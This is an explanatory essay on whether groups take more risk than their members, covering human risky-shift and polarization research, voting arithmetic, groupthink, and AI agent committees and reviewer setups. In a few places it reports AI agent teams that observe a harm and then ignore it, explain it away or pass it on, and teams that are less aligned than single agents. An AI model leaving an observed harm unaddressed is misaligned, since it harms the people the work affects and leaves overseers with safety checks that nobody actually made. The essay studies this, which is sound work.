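# Risk-taking by groups of AI agents and by mixed human-AI committees

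## What counts as a group taking more risk?

In group decision-making, several members arrive at one choice that binds them all, as happens in juries, company boards and the panels that clear rockets for launch. Since the 1960s, psychologists have asked whether such groups accept more risk than their members would alone. The question matters wherever a group must approve or reject something that might do harm, such as releasing a product or granting access to a dangerous tool.

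Some members of decision-making groups are now AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that the companies building the most capable AI models increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. A decision about whether software is safe enough to release may therefore depend on a group of AI systems, or on a group of AI systems and people.

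### The members and the groups

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that carries out a task using tools, which are functions that read a file, run code, send a message or transfer money. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for what agents may do, describes how an agent works in a loop. A control program gives the model the task and a record of what it has done so far. The model outputs either the next tool call or a signal that the task is complete. If the model outputs a tool call, the control program runs it, adds the result to the record and repeats the loop.

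Agents form groups in several ways, and in some of these groups the members never decide anything together.

Agents that discuss and vote come closest to a human committee. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), three agents discuss a moral dilemma over several rounds, and then each reflects on it privately. A panel can also vote without talking. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected separate approve-or-reject votes from 28 language models and worked out how committees drawn from those votes would have decided.

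Some groups of agents divide up a task instead of deciding a question together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one project manager split a job into eight modules and hand them out to eight coders, who had no direct channel to one another. Such a team finishes with a working product but never votes on whether it is safe.

In a proposer-and-reviewer arrangement, one agent does the work and another must approve it. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried this. A coder submitted each piece, and a reviewer either approved it or asked for changes until it was good enough. The reviewer was a separate agent, a fellow coder or the manager. Simon Willison's notes on *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, list one model checking another in a loop among the common patterns for building with language models, along with voting and a coordinator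 with workers.

A mixed committee is a group in which people and AI systems both contribute to one decision. The AI may vote, or it may only take part in the discussion. *The Empty Chair* (2025), for instance, is about using language models to bring missing perspectives into people's policy discussions. An AI without a vote can still affect the outcome, because the voters hear its arguments.

### Accept or reject

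A model from economics provides a common way to describe these different groups. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) describes an organisation that receives a stream of projects. Good projects make a profit on average and bad ones make a loss. Each of *n* members approves or rejects every project, and the organisation accepts a project if at least *k* members approve it. Every member is fallible but more likely to approve a good project than a bad one.

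The organisation can then make two kinds of error. A **false approval** is approving something that should have been stopped, and a **false rejection** is stopping something that should have been approved. These names are safer than the statistical labels "type I" and "type II", which different authors use in opposite senses, so a reader can mistake one error for the other. Sah and Stiglitz use "type I error" for turning down a good project. Li and Hai build on the same model but use the term for accepting a bad one. Statisticians who work on clinical studies use it in the same sense as Li and Hai. For example, *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) defines a type I error as declaring a positive outcome when the truth is negative.

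Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, an earlier working paper by Sah and Stiglitz, shows that "polyarchies", where one member's approval is enough, accept a larger share of bad projects, while "hierarchies", where every level must approve, reject a larger share of good ones.

Here, a project "should have been stopped" if its average result would be bad, regardless of what happens the one time somebody tries it. Approving a release with a 3% chance of disaster is a mistake if the disaster is bad enough, even though the release would go well 97 times in 100. This makes real committees hard to grade, because we can see how a decision turned out but not how likely that outcome was. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases whose answer they already know. Li and Hai, for example, had models review 357 short computer programs,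 157 of which contained a planted fault that made the program fail an official test.

### One release, three committees

Suppose a release gains 10 if it goes well and loses 1,000 if it goes badly, in whatever unit the committee uses to count benefit and harm. If *p* is the chance of harm, the expected value of approving is

10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 10 − 1,010*p*.

This is above zero only when *p* is below 10/1,010, or about 0.99%. A committee that maximises expected value approves below that threshold and rejects above it. If the true chance of harm is 3%, the expected value is 10 − 30.3 = −20.3, so approving is a false approval. The following three committees approve anyway.

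One committee knows from its analysts that the chance of harm is 3%, nobody disputes the figure, and the members vote yes. This committee has an **appetite for risk** that the stated stakes do not justify. For the release to break even at 3%, the harm would have to be about 323, not 1,000, so the members are acting as though the harm were a third of its stated size or less. Perhaps the harm falls on outsiders, or perhaps the wording of the choice affected the members. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) cite Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people tend to prefer an uncertain loss to a certain one, but a certain gain to an uncertain one, even when the options are worth the same on average. A committee that sees the release as a way to avoid a sure loss of market share may well be readier to gamble than one that sees it as a bonus.

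Another committee believes that the chance is 0.5%. Given that belief, the release is worth 10 − 5.05 = +4.95, so a careful committee should approve it. Its members have made an **error of judgement**, but they have no unusual taste for danger. Sah and Stiglitz's model covers only this kind of failure, because they assume that members want the same things and differ only in how they interpret the evidence.

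The remaining committee never discusses safety. Its agenda covers the price and the launch date, and each member assumes that somebody else has dealt with it, so nobody estimates the risk. This is **a check that nobody made**. One source of such gaps is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to act less against a harm when others could also act. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for it in their agents' working records. A separate model read each record and noted whether any agent had tested the finished system as a whole and whether any had observed the harm. If an agent had observed the harm, the model also noted whether an agent tried to fix the problem, passed it to someone else, explained it away or ignored it. These notes distinguish a harm that nobody looked for from one that a member saw and left to the others, who did not act either.

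All three committees lose 20.3 on average, and their minutes might be identical, but they need different remedies. The committee that already has an accurate risk figure needs other incentives, or a limit that it cannot waive. Better evidence would change the decision of the committee that believes the risk is 0.5%. Telling its members to be more cautious would work only if they became so cautious that they also refused releases whose risk really is 0.5%. The committee that never asked about the risk needs someone whose job is to ask.

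Failing to ask about a risk sometimes reflects an unspoken belief that the risk is small. It can even be sensible, because checking takes time and money; Sah and Stiglitz point out that perfect decisions would be easy if evaluation were free. An observer can tell the two committees apart by interrupting the meeting and asking how large the risk is. One will answer 0.5% and give reasons, while the other has no estimate. The causes can also mix, as when members who are keen on a gamble find reasons to skip a test that might count against it. An observer who sees only the final decision cannot separate these causes.

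Researchers can learn about a group's appetite for risk by stating the odds openly. Cases with known answers reveal error, though a member may also wrongly approve a case they considered doubtful but worth the risk. To find out whether members skip checks, researchers have to let them choose whether to test, then record what they do.

### Riskier than whom?

To say that a group took more risk, we also need a baseline. Suppose all five members of a committee know that the same release has a 3% chance of harm. Before they meet, each writes down the highest chance of harm they would accept: 0.5%, 1%, 3.5%, 4% and 5%. After talking, they settle on a limit of 3.5% and approve the release. Whether the group took more risk depends on which baseline we use.

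The group took more risk than its **average member** would have. The mean of the five limits is 2.8%, so the average member would have said no, and the group moved 0.7 percentage points toward risk. A *group shift* is the difference between a group's decision and the average of what its members chose alone beforehand. A *risky shift* is toward more risk, and a *cautious shift* is toward less.

To measure a shift, researchers must question the members before they meet. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents made 120 risky choices alone and then 60 more in pairs. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) compares the position that a group of simulated people agreed on with the ratings its members gave before the discussion. The mean shift over its 24 baseline configurations was only −0.09 scale points, but the standard deviation among them was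 0.56. Some groups evidently shifted noticeably, and shifts in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero.

Compared with the **majority of private votes taken before discussion**, the five-member committee took no extra risk. Three of the five limits were above 3%, so a vote before discussion would also have approved the release. The limit of 3.5% is the middle one of the five, while two very cautious members pull the average down. A group can therefore show a risky shift without anyone changing their mind, entirely because of how it combines its members' judgements. Kerr and colleagues conclude from their theoretical analysis that there is no simple answer to whether groups or individuals are more biased, and that the process a group uses to turn many judgements into one matters most.

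The **best member** is a harder standard. Given the stakes, the right limit is about 0.99%, so the member who wrote 1% was almost exactly right, and she would have rejected the release. Compared with her, the group looks reckless. Jason Collins's course notes *Group deliberation* cite two reviews of the accuracy of human groups. Hill's 1982 review of 50 years of research found that groups were typically about as accurate as their second-best member. Gigone and Hastie's 1997 review found that they were more accurate than the typical member but less accurate than the best. Whether a group seems to have done well therefore depends on which member it is compared with. The best member is a somewhat unfair standard, because a real committee seldom knows beforehand who that is.

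None of this helps with a team that divides the work, because no member ever held a view on the whole. The natural comparison for such teams is the single-agent baseline, in which **one agent is given the whole task**. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it across 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, and Srinivasan and colleagues followed them in using it. Srinivasan and colleagues ran two versions of the single agent, one plain and one with two added sentences making it responsible for the safety of what it built. Without the second version, the effect of safety reminders given to a team might be wrongly credited to the team's structure. They treat the single agent's choice as the target because, in their view, it reflects how a fully informed and well-intentioned decision-maker would act. That is an assumption, since a single agent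 can also overlook a fault, and a team that matches it then has not achieved much.

Moving toward risk also differs from moving away from the right answer. Kerr and colleagues define *relative bias* as *B* − *b*, where *b* is the distance between individual judgements and an unbiased standard, and *B* is the same distance for groups. If members' limits average 0.3% and they agree on 0.9% after discussion, they have made a risky shift but come much closer to the correct limit of 0.99%.

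### What caution costs

On their own, those members would have rejected releases worth approving. The harm from a false rejection is easy to miss, because it consists of a useful drug or security fix that never reaches anyone. In the running example, rejecting a release whose true risk is 0.5% gives up 4.95 on average, while approving one at 3% loses 20.3, about as much as four such false rejections. The ratio is far smaller than the hundredfold difference between the gain of 10 and the loss of 1,000 because, at 3%, the disaster usually does not happen.

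Suppose 100 releases come before a committee, 90 good ones with a 0.5% chance of harm and 10 bad ones with a 3% chance. Approving everything yields 445.5 from the good releases and loses 203 on the bad ones, for a net expected gain of 242.5. A strict committee that stops all ten bad releases does worse than having no committee if it also rejects more than 41 of the 90 good ones. If 20 of the 100 releases are bad, approving everything loses 10 on average, so a strict committee can reject more good releases and still do better than no committee. Sah and Stiglitz make the general point that when nearly all the projects on offer are good, scrutiny does more harm than good.

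*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) studies rules for approving industrial processes from limited data, and varies how heavily the rule penalises a false acceptance relative to a false rejection. As the penalty rises, false acceptances fall quickly and false rejections climb, especially for sound processes that only narrowly meet the standard. Few fields set this balance by weighing the consequences of each error. Grieve notes that clinical studies customarily allow a 5% rate of false positives and a 10% or 20% rate of false negatives, and he calls these values arbitrary because they don't take those consequences into account.

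## Do human groups take more risk than their members?

Few committees state how much risk they would accept, so psychologists had to find a way to quantify it. Stoner used short stories in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). People gave their answers alone, then met in groups and agreed on an answer to each story, and Stoner compared the individual answers with the group ones.

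The stories come from what psychologists now call the choice dilemmas questionnaire, which has 12 items. UBC Sauder's *Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire (CDQ)* gives a sample item in which a man with severe heart disease can either give up many of his strongest habits or have an operation that may succeed or kill him. Respondents imagine advising him and give the lowest chance of success at which he should have the operation. The options are usually 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 chances in 10, plus refusing the operation whatever the odds. Lower answers mean more risk, so someone who answers "3 in 10" would advise surgery even if the man had 7 chances in 10 of dying.

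Stoner's groups accepted lower odds of success than their members had accepted on average, a result that became known as the risky shift. One might reasonably have expected members to meet near the middle, where nobody has to concede much, or to become more cautious for fear of looking foolhardy in front of the others.

Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem repeated the experiment in 1962 and found the same thing. They also asked the members for their private opinions after the discussion, and asked some of them again two to six weeks later. These answers were riskier than the ones members gave before the discussion, so the members had evidently not just gone along with a group answer they privately thought reckless.

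Wallach, Kogan and Bem suspected that groups take more risk because members who will share the blame for a failure each fear it less, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. In 1964 they ran a version with real consequences. People chose how hard an exam question to attempt, harder questions paid more, and groups again took more risk. Diffusion of responsibility is not the whole explanation, though. If it were, every committee would be a little more reckless than its members, and the remedy would be to make somebody answer for the decision.

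### Some stories made groups more cautious

The average over 12 stories hid the fact that groups became more cautious on a few of them, as Frode Nordhøy noticed in 1962 and Stoner confirmed in 1968. One is about an engaged couple who have had sharp disagreements, and whose counsellor tells them that a happy marriage is possible but not assured. Another, which the psychologist David Myers made familiar, is about a man with two children, a secure but poorly paid job and no savings, who is thinking of cashing in his life insurance to buy a speculative stock. People usually want better odds for his investment after discussing it than they did before.

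This pattern is hard to explain by diffusion of responsibility. If sharing the blame made groups bolder, they should take more risk in the stories about marriage and life insurance as well as in the one about the operation, but they don't. The stories differ in whether people favour risk or caution before the discussion starts. Stoner found in 1968 that groups shifted toward risk where widely held values favoured risk, and toward caution where those values favoured caution.

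In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that group discussion also shifts opinions that don't involve risk. They had French students discuss statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, and measured their opinions on a scale from −3 to +3. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review of ten such studies by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, reports that the students' mildly favourable average opinion of de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18 after discussion, while their mildly unfavourable opinion of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. Moscovici and Zavalloni called this *group polarization*, a shift further in the direction toward which the members already leaned on average. The term is a little misleading, because in ordinary speech a polarized group has split into two camps, whereas here the group moves together.

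The risky shift and the cautious shift could now count as two cases of one effect. A group's average can rise from 0.90 to 1.18 without anyone going past the member who was most extreme at the start. Macmillan's textbook section *Group Decision Making* exaggerates the effect by describing the group as ending up more extreme than any of its members were at the start, though that can happen. The evidence is also stronger for the risky shift than for the cautious one. Lamm and colleagues report that Fraser, Gouge and Billig (1971) used a seven-point scale on which low numbers meant risk. Discussion moved the average from 2.42 to 1.67 where people already preferred the risky option, but only from 5.27 to 5.45 where they preferred the cautious one. Lamm and colleagues count polarization only for the risky stories.

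Three of the studies in the review included people who answered the same question twice without any discussion in between. Their answers did not change, so something in the group, rather than the repeated question, caused the shift.

### A shift with nobody persuaded

Like the release committee with its five limits, a group can shift without any psychological cause, simply because of how it combines its members' answers. Suppose five people read the story about the operation and demand at least 3, 3, 3, 5 and 9 chances in 10 of success. Their average is 4.6, but a group that adopts the majority's answer will choose 3, a risky shift of 1.6. If five others demand 7, 7, 7, 5 and 1, their average is 5.4 and the majority answer is 7, a cautious shift of 1.6.

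James Davis developed this idea into a general theory, *social decision schemes*, in 1973. A scheme is a table. Each row is a possible split in the members' initial opinions, such as three for one option and two for another. Each column is an option, and each cell gives the probability that a group with that split chooses that option. Under a strict majority scheme, the cell for the larger side is 1 and the other is 0. A researcher who knows how often each split occurs can multiply those frequencies through the table to predict how often groups will choose each option, then compare different tables to see which best fits the groups' actual choices.

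For a yes-or-no question and five members, the majority scheme comes down to one formula. If each member independently favours the risky option with probability *p*, the group picks it with probability

*P* = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

At *p* = 0.6 this is 0.683, and at *p* = 0.4 it is 0.317. At 0.5 nothing changes. A majority vote therefore exaggerates whatever lean the members already have, in either direction, which is just what group polarization looks like from outside. More members make it stronger: with nine, a lean of 0.6 becomes 0.733. (The independence matters here. If all nine members would always answer alike, the group picks the risky option exactly as often as one of them does.)

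Davis's theory also allows for groups in which the majority does not rule. If a puzzle has an answer that anyone can recognise once they hear it, one member who knows it may be enough for the group to get it right. Psychologists call this scheme "truth wins". People seldom recognise the right answer to a story about a heart operation when they hear it, so a majority scheme is a more natural guess for that kind of question.

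Arithmetic alone can't explain the whole effect, because Wallach, Kogan and Bem's members also changed their private answers. But that doesn't necessarily mean every member became bolder. Lamm and colleagues propose that much of the effect comes from a minority moving toward the majority. In their example, four members start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, for an average of +1.5. If only the last member moves, to 0, the group's average rises to +2.0, which is more extreme. But the members' average distance from the neutral point falls from 2.5 to 2.0, so a researcher who looked only at group averages would conclude that members had become more extreme when they had become more moderate on average.

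They don't claim that this accounts for everything. In one of the experiments they discuss, individual members' positions also grew more extreme, which a dissenter moving to the middle cannot explain.

### Arguments and appearances

According to the persuasive-arguments theory, people who already agree with the majority can become more certain by hearing new arguments for their view. Three people might all lean toward the operation, one because she thinks the disease will kill the man anyway, one because he thinks the man would hate a restricted life, and one because she trusts surgeons. After they talk, each has three reasons instead of one. A group that leans one way will mostly produce arguments for that way, so its members become surer of their view. This depends on members having different reasons for the same conclusion, because if all three had started with the same reason, they would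 have heard nothing new.

The rival theory, social comparison, is about how people wish to appear. Roger Brown argued in 1965 that people like to think of themselves as at least as daring as their peers in situations where daring is admired. When they learn in discussion that the others are just as bold, they take more risk to stay at least as daring. Where people admire caution, the same wish makes them more careful. On this view, learning what the others chose should be enough to change people's choices, and the others' reasons don't matter.

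The theories overlap a lot in practice, since people in a meeting hear each other's reasons and positions at the same time. *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking* (Wallach and Kogan, 1964) separated the effects of learning what risks one's peers favour, discussing, and having to reach a consensus. Discussion produced the risky shift whether or not the group had to agree at the end, while merely exchanging positions drew people toward the average. That fits the arguments theory better than Brown's. Later results were less clear. In another experiment, people shifted significantly when they only saw each other's answers, when they discussed without exchanging answers, and when they did both.

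A cleverer test uses groups split evenly between two opposing views. If people mainly want to stand out among those who share their values, each side should become more extreme and the gap between them should widen. If people are moved mainly by arguments, the gap should narrow, because each side hears good arguments from the other, perhaps for the first time. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments of this kind with 455 undergraduates, in which the gap narrowed greatly. The usual polarization also occurred, but it was small compared with the two sides' movement toward each other.

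Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron objected in 1977 that comparison supplies the motive to shift and that arguments only make shifting easier. In reply, *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* maintained that arguments were an adequate explanation by themselves. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review, *Group Polarization*, pooled the experiments from both sides and found substantial evidence for both processes, each of which could operate without the other. The effects of arguments tended to be larger than those of comparison. That seems a fair conclusion about the experiments, but the ranking would not necessarily hold in a boardroom, because an experimenter can strengthen either effect by giving people better arguments or making their answers more public.

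Both theories also leave out the effect of repetition. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) controlled how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often that member heard the others speak about it. Stating an opinion repeatedly made the speaker's own view more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments and built them into their own. So a long meeting can make opinions more extreme even after nobody has anything new to say.

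These mechanisms differ in how they affect members' judgement and appetite for risk, either of which can cause a bad decision. Majority arithmetic changes neither. Comparison increases appetite for risk, because members who want to look suitably bold accept worse odds. Arguments can make judgement better or worse. New evidence about how often the operation fails should change anyone's mind, and a group that shifts because of it has corrected an error. But if members hear more evidence for one side mainly because more of them already favoured it, they may become more confident than is justified.

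### When the group can lose money

The choice dilemmas questionnaire describes imaginary people facing decisions such as whether to have an operation, so the answers have no real consequences. It also states no payoffs from which anyone could calculate the right answer. Some critics thought the risky shift might be peculiar to this questionnaire, because it did not appear with a revised scale and other statistical methods.

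In *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, a thesis at Michigan State University, Runyan had groups agree on a gamble on behalf of an outside person, who was sometimes real and sometimes imaginary. Whether the person was real made no difference to the level of risk. Groups of friends chose more risk than groups of strangers, and groups that only gave advice chose more risk than groups whose decision was binding. The difference between advisory and binding groups fits diffusion of responsibility rather well. That theory failed to explain why groups shift in general, but responsibility may still affect risk-taking.

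Economists later replaced the stories with lotteries and paid people according to what they chose. In a common method, from Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people choose between a safe and a risky lottery in a series of pairs. In the low-stakes form, the safe lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both lotteries in a pair, and it rises from 10% in the first pair to 100% in the last. At 40%, the safe lottery is worth $1.76 on average and the risky one $1.60. At 50%, they are worth $1.80 and about $1.98. Someone who cares only about the average payout therefore switches to the risky lottery at the fifth pair, and someone who switches later is averse to risk.

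In *Comparing Small-Group and Individual Behavior in Lottery-Choice Experiments*, Baker, Laury and Williams (2008) gave such menus to individuals and to groups of three. The average switching point did not differ significantly between groups and other people who decided alone, although the pattern of choices varied with the chance of winning. In a second comparison, the same people chose alone, then in a group, then alone again. This comparison matches the definition of a group shift, and it showed a shift toward caution, with groups making more safe choices than their own members had made on average.

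*Risk Preference Differentials of Small Groups and Individuals* (Shupp and Williams, 2008) measured how much a lottery was worth to people. Groups were more averse to risk than individuals when the chance of winning was low, and tended to be less averse when it was high. Groups also differed less from one another than individuals did. *Group and Individual Risk Preferences* (Masclet and colleagues, 2009) found a similar result with groups whose anonymous members had to vote until they were unanimous. When the chance of winning was low, these groups picked the safe lottery more often than individuals did. Members who had been more willing to gamble were also more likely to change their vote to match the group.

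The menus don't quite show that money makes groups careful. In the first four pairs of Holt and Laury's menu, the safe lottery also pays more on average. A group that picks it more often there may have less appetite for risk, or it may just make fewer mistakes, as when one member stops another from chasing the $3.85. The later pairs help distinguish these explanations because the risky lottery pays more on average there, so caution would still favor the safe lottery but better calculation would not. Shupp and Williams found groups a little bolder at good odds, which looks more like better calculation than a general taste for safety.

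The lottery experiments differ from the questionnaire in other ways, so it's hard to attribute their different results to money alone. The lotteries state the odds, while respondents to the questionnaire have to supply them. The lottery groups are also often smaller. And values about marriage, surgery and ambition matter little in a choice between $1.60 and $0.10, so people have less to argue about or show off.

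Where no answer is demonstrably right, groups do not seem to be much more consistent than individuals either. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* cites earlier findings on the Allais paradoxes, pairs of lottery choices in which many people contradict themselves, in that no fixed way of valuing the prizes, weighted by their chances, would lead to both choices. Groups contradicted themselves as often as individuals did.

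Release committees mostly take risks with other people's welfare, and paid experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this makes people more cautious. *Higher-order risk preferences in social settings* reviews these experiments and describes a task in which people decide how much to invest in a lottery that pays off one time in three. Matthias Sutter found that people invested more when others' payoffs depended on their decision. Füllbrunn and Luhan used the same task with another design and found that people invested less. Several studies using the Holt and Laury menu of lottery choices found no significant effect. These results are too mixed to predict whether a committee will be more careful with strangers' money than with its own.

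### Pairs that meet in the middle

A lottery menu records a group's choice at a single moment. *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making*, a June 2026 Caltech paper by Wenning Deng, Ketika Garg and Dean Mobbs, reports an experiment on how people adjust to each other over many decisions. Players looked for rewards in a row of nine locations. Locations further along the row offered larger rewards but a higher chance of attack by a cartoon predator, and players had to learn the chances from experience. They played 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a stranger. In the paired rounds, each player guessed what the other would choose and then chose a location, and both avatars went to the location halfway between their choices.

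In this set-up, a cautious player who expected her partner to choose location 8 could stubbornly choose 2 to bring the pair back to 5. The preprint *Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging* reports that people tended to compromise instead, both in a first sample of 250 and in a confirmatory sample of 514. They compromised more when their partner compromised in return.

People took slightly more risk in pairs than alone, a tiny risky shift. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, which later tested AI agents in the same game, reports the human averages. In the second half of the solo rounds, people chose location 4.94 on average and the predator caught them 32.7% of the time. In the paired rounds, the joint location averaged 5.06 and the capture rate was 34.1%.

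However, the locations that people *chose* in the paired rounds averaged only 4.85, slightly more cautious than when they played alone. The halfway points should also average 4.85, and the most likely reason they don't is rounding. Two players who choose 4 and 7 have no location exactly between them, and if the game always sends them forward, to 6, pairs will end up further out than their members chose on average. The pairs' shift toward risk would then have come from the rule for combining choices, as in the majority arithmetic above, even though the players themselves became slightly more cautious.

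The larger effect was on the spread, with a standard deviation of 1.36 for solo choices and 0.93 for joint locations, as expected when a rule averages two people. Bold players moved back more than cautious players moved forward, which matches what Masclet and colleagues saw in their voters. These results don't contradict group polarization, because averaging, unlike a majority vote, doesn't tend to exaggerate a group's leaning, and these strangers never exchanged arguments.

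After each round the players divided the credit or the blame. They claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, even though they could see what each had chosen. The player who had made the riskier choice accepted more of the responsibility, especially after a capture, and the cautious one deflected it. Players with a stronger bias in their own favour also compromised less. The researchers think this can reinforce itself, with two biased partners opposing each other more and more strongly. The players kept track of who was at fault, whereas Wallach, Kogan and Bem had imagined blame spreading evenly across the group.

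### Groupthink

The best-known theory of bad group decisions concerns a different problem. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis blamed *groupthink* for American foreign-policy disasters, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. Groupthink occurs when the members of a close-knit group wish for unanimity so strongly that it overrides their motivation to appraise the alternatives realistically. They keep doubts to themselves, pressure anyone who voices one, and take silence for agreement. Janis thought the danger was greatest when a close-knit group was cut off from outsiders, was under stress, and had a leader who made his preference known early.

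Groupthink makes different predictions from group polarization, which doesn't require anyone to hide an opinion and occurs even among strangers who met ten minutes earlier. Groupthink could produce caution as well as recklessness, if the leader wants caution. The theory attributes risky decisions mostly to missed checks, because members never ask questions whose answers might divide them.

Groupthink has done poorly as a general theory, although parts of it are familiar from ordinary meetings. Experiments have mostly failed to support its central claim, that cohesion leads groups to suppress doubt. Matie Flowers (1977) varied both the leader's style and how well the members knew each other. Groups with an open leader proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but cohesion made no difference. Carrie Leana (1985) also found that directive leaders narrowed the discussion,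 but in her experiment the members of *less* cohesive groups withheld more information, the reverse of what Janis expected. This may be because people find it easier to disagree with friends than with strangers. Studies of polarization also suggest that well-established groups polarize less than new ones. Runyan's finding that groups of friends were bolder is some evidence for Janis's view, though choosing more risk is not the same as suppressing doubt.

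Janis also chose most of his historical cases because they had ended badly, and he knew the outcomes when he looked for symptoms of groupthink. Groups that make good decisions also pressure dissenters and congratulate themselves, but their meetings are rarely written about. A fair test would count the symptoms in a set of decisions before anyone knew the outcomes. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller raised several of these objections in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) and complained that people had accepted the theory for its intuitive appeal. Commentators often add the launch of the space shuttle Challenger to Janis's list, but that case has the same problem.

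Only the part of groupthink theory about leaders has held up. It is narrower than the full theory, and a group can act on it, for instance by having the chair speak last. Janis also recommended appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan.

### Predicting an unfamiliar group

Anyone who meets a new kind of group, then, should not begin by asking whether groups are risky. The more useful thing to know is what its members would choose alone, and not only on average: 3, 3, 3, 5 and 9 has the same mean as 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, but a majority rule treats them very differently. Given the private answers and the rule, part of the shift is predictable before anyone opens their mouth. If *m* is the average of the private answers, *R* is what the group's rule would produce from them without discussion, and *G* is what the group finally decides, then

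*G* − *m* = (*R* − *m*) + (*G* − *R*).

The first bracket measures the effect of the rule, and the second the effect of discussion. Suppose the five people who demanded 3, 3, 3, 5 and 9 talk and settle on 1 chance in 10. The total shift is −3.6, of which the majority rule accounts for −1.6 and the discussion for −2. This split is accurate only if the guess about the rule is right. Groups that officially need unanimity often follow the majority in practice, so an *R* based on the official rule would put some of the shift in the wrong bracket.

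The research supports a few predictions about the effect of discussion. Discussion will probably make a group that already leans toward approving more willing to approve, and a group that leans toward refusing more reluctant, though the evidence for the second effect is weaker. A group that starts out split into two camps should converge. Discussion should help more when someone can demonstrate the right answer than when the choice is a matter of taste. Large shifts toward risk would be surprising if the odds are explicit and the members' own money is at stake.

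These findings assume that someone has pointed out the risk to the group. Stoner's participants could not overlook it, because their whole task was to name acceptable odds, and the lottery players were given the odds in writing. A working committee can forget to ask about risk, and sixty years of experiments on group shifts provide almost no evidence of how often that happens.

Psychologists never had groups to study in which all the members were nearly the same. The persuasive-arguments theory predicts that such groups will hardly shift, because each member already knows what the others are about to say. But Brauer and colleagues' result suggests that members who keep repeating one another's arguments might talk themselves into more and more extreme positions without learning anything.

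## Do AI agents become bolder or more cautious when they discuss a decision?

AI agents readily change their answers when they see what other agents think, but no experiment has shown that this moves them consistently toward risk or toward caution. Groups of agents have become more willing to harm one person to help several and more inclined to call harmless text unsafe, but they barely shifted in a simulation of the French experiment on polarization. The agents' starting positions may partly explain these results, because group polarization depends on which way members lean before they talk.

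### The lean of a single model

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six language models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone past obstacles in uncertain wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and choosing an investment strategy. The researchers asked them how risky each situation was and what they would do, in order to separate appetite for risk from errors of judgement.

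The researchers then estimated how boldly each model acted at each level of risk it reported. A model's score is its average choice across those levels, on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). Two models can therefore get different scores even if they report the same levels of risk.

Five of the six models kept almost the same order, from cautious to bold, in all three tasks. The exception, xAI's Grok 4, was the boldest of the six in the drone task and the most cautious in the tasks involving patients and money. The researchers report perfect agreement between the tasks without Grok 4, but this result is weaker than it sounds because they excluded the model for disagreeing. The models also differed less from one another than the people did.

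Models differ more in poker. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six newer models played Texas Hold'em, first at tables where all six players were copies of one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 voluntarily put chips into about 45% of hands. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did so in only 18% to 23%. When the researchers raised the main compulsory bet from 10 chips to 200 and kept starting stacks at 1,000, most models entered fewer hands, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

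They also set up mixed tables with one copy of each model. GPT-5.4 played more boldly at these tables than before and Gemini 3.1 Pro more cautiously, while the other four did not change significantly. This resembles polarization, but the players were opponents and never had to decide anything together. Entering more hands is also a good strategy against opponents who often fold. GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands at mixed tables, compared with 17% against copies of itself, so it may have been exploiting more timid players rather than becoming more willing to take risks.

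### Why copies of one model start out alike

Many of the group experiments use several copies of the same model. The copies have identical parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. If they also receive the same prompt, their answers differ only because the model picks each word partly at random.

That randomness can be very small. Sun and colleagues presented each model with the same situations 30 times, clearing its memory in between. Among trials with similar risk ratings, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common choice 99.7% of the time. Grok 4 was the least consistent, at 80.3%.

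This limits how far a majority vote can shift a group of copies. If each of three copies independently approves a case with probability *p*, the majority approves it with probability

*P* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

At *p* = 0.6 this is 0.648, a noticeable shift toward approval. At *p* = 0.997 it is 0.99997, so the panel does almost exactly what one copy would have done. Voting among copies therefore mostly affects cases where one copy could easily decide either way. In the rest, the panel repeats the model's usual decision, even when it is wrong.

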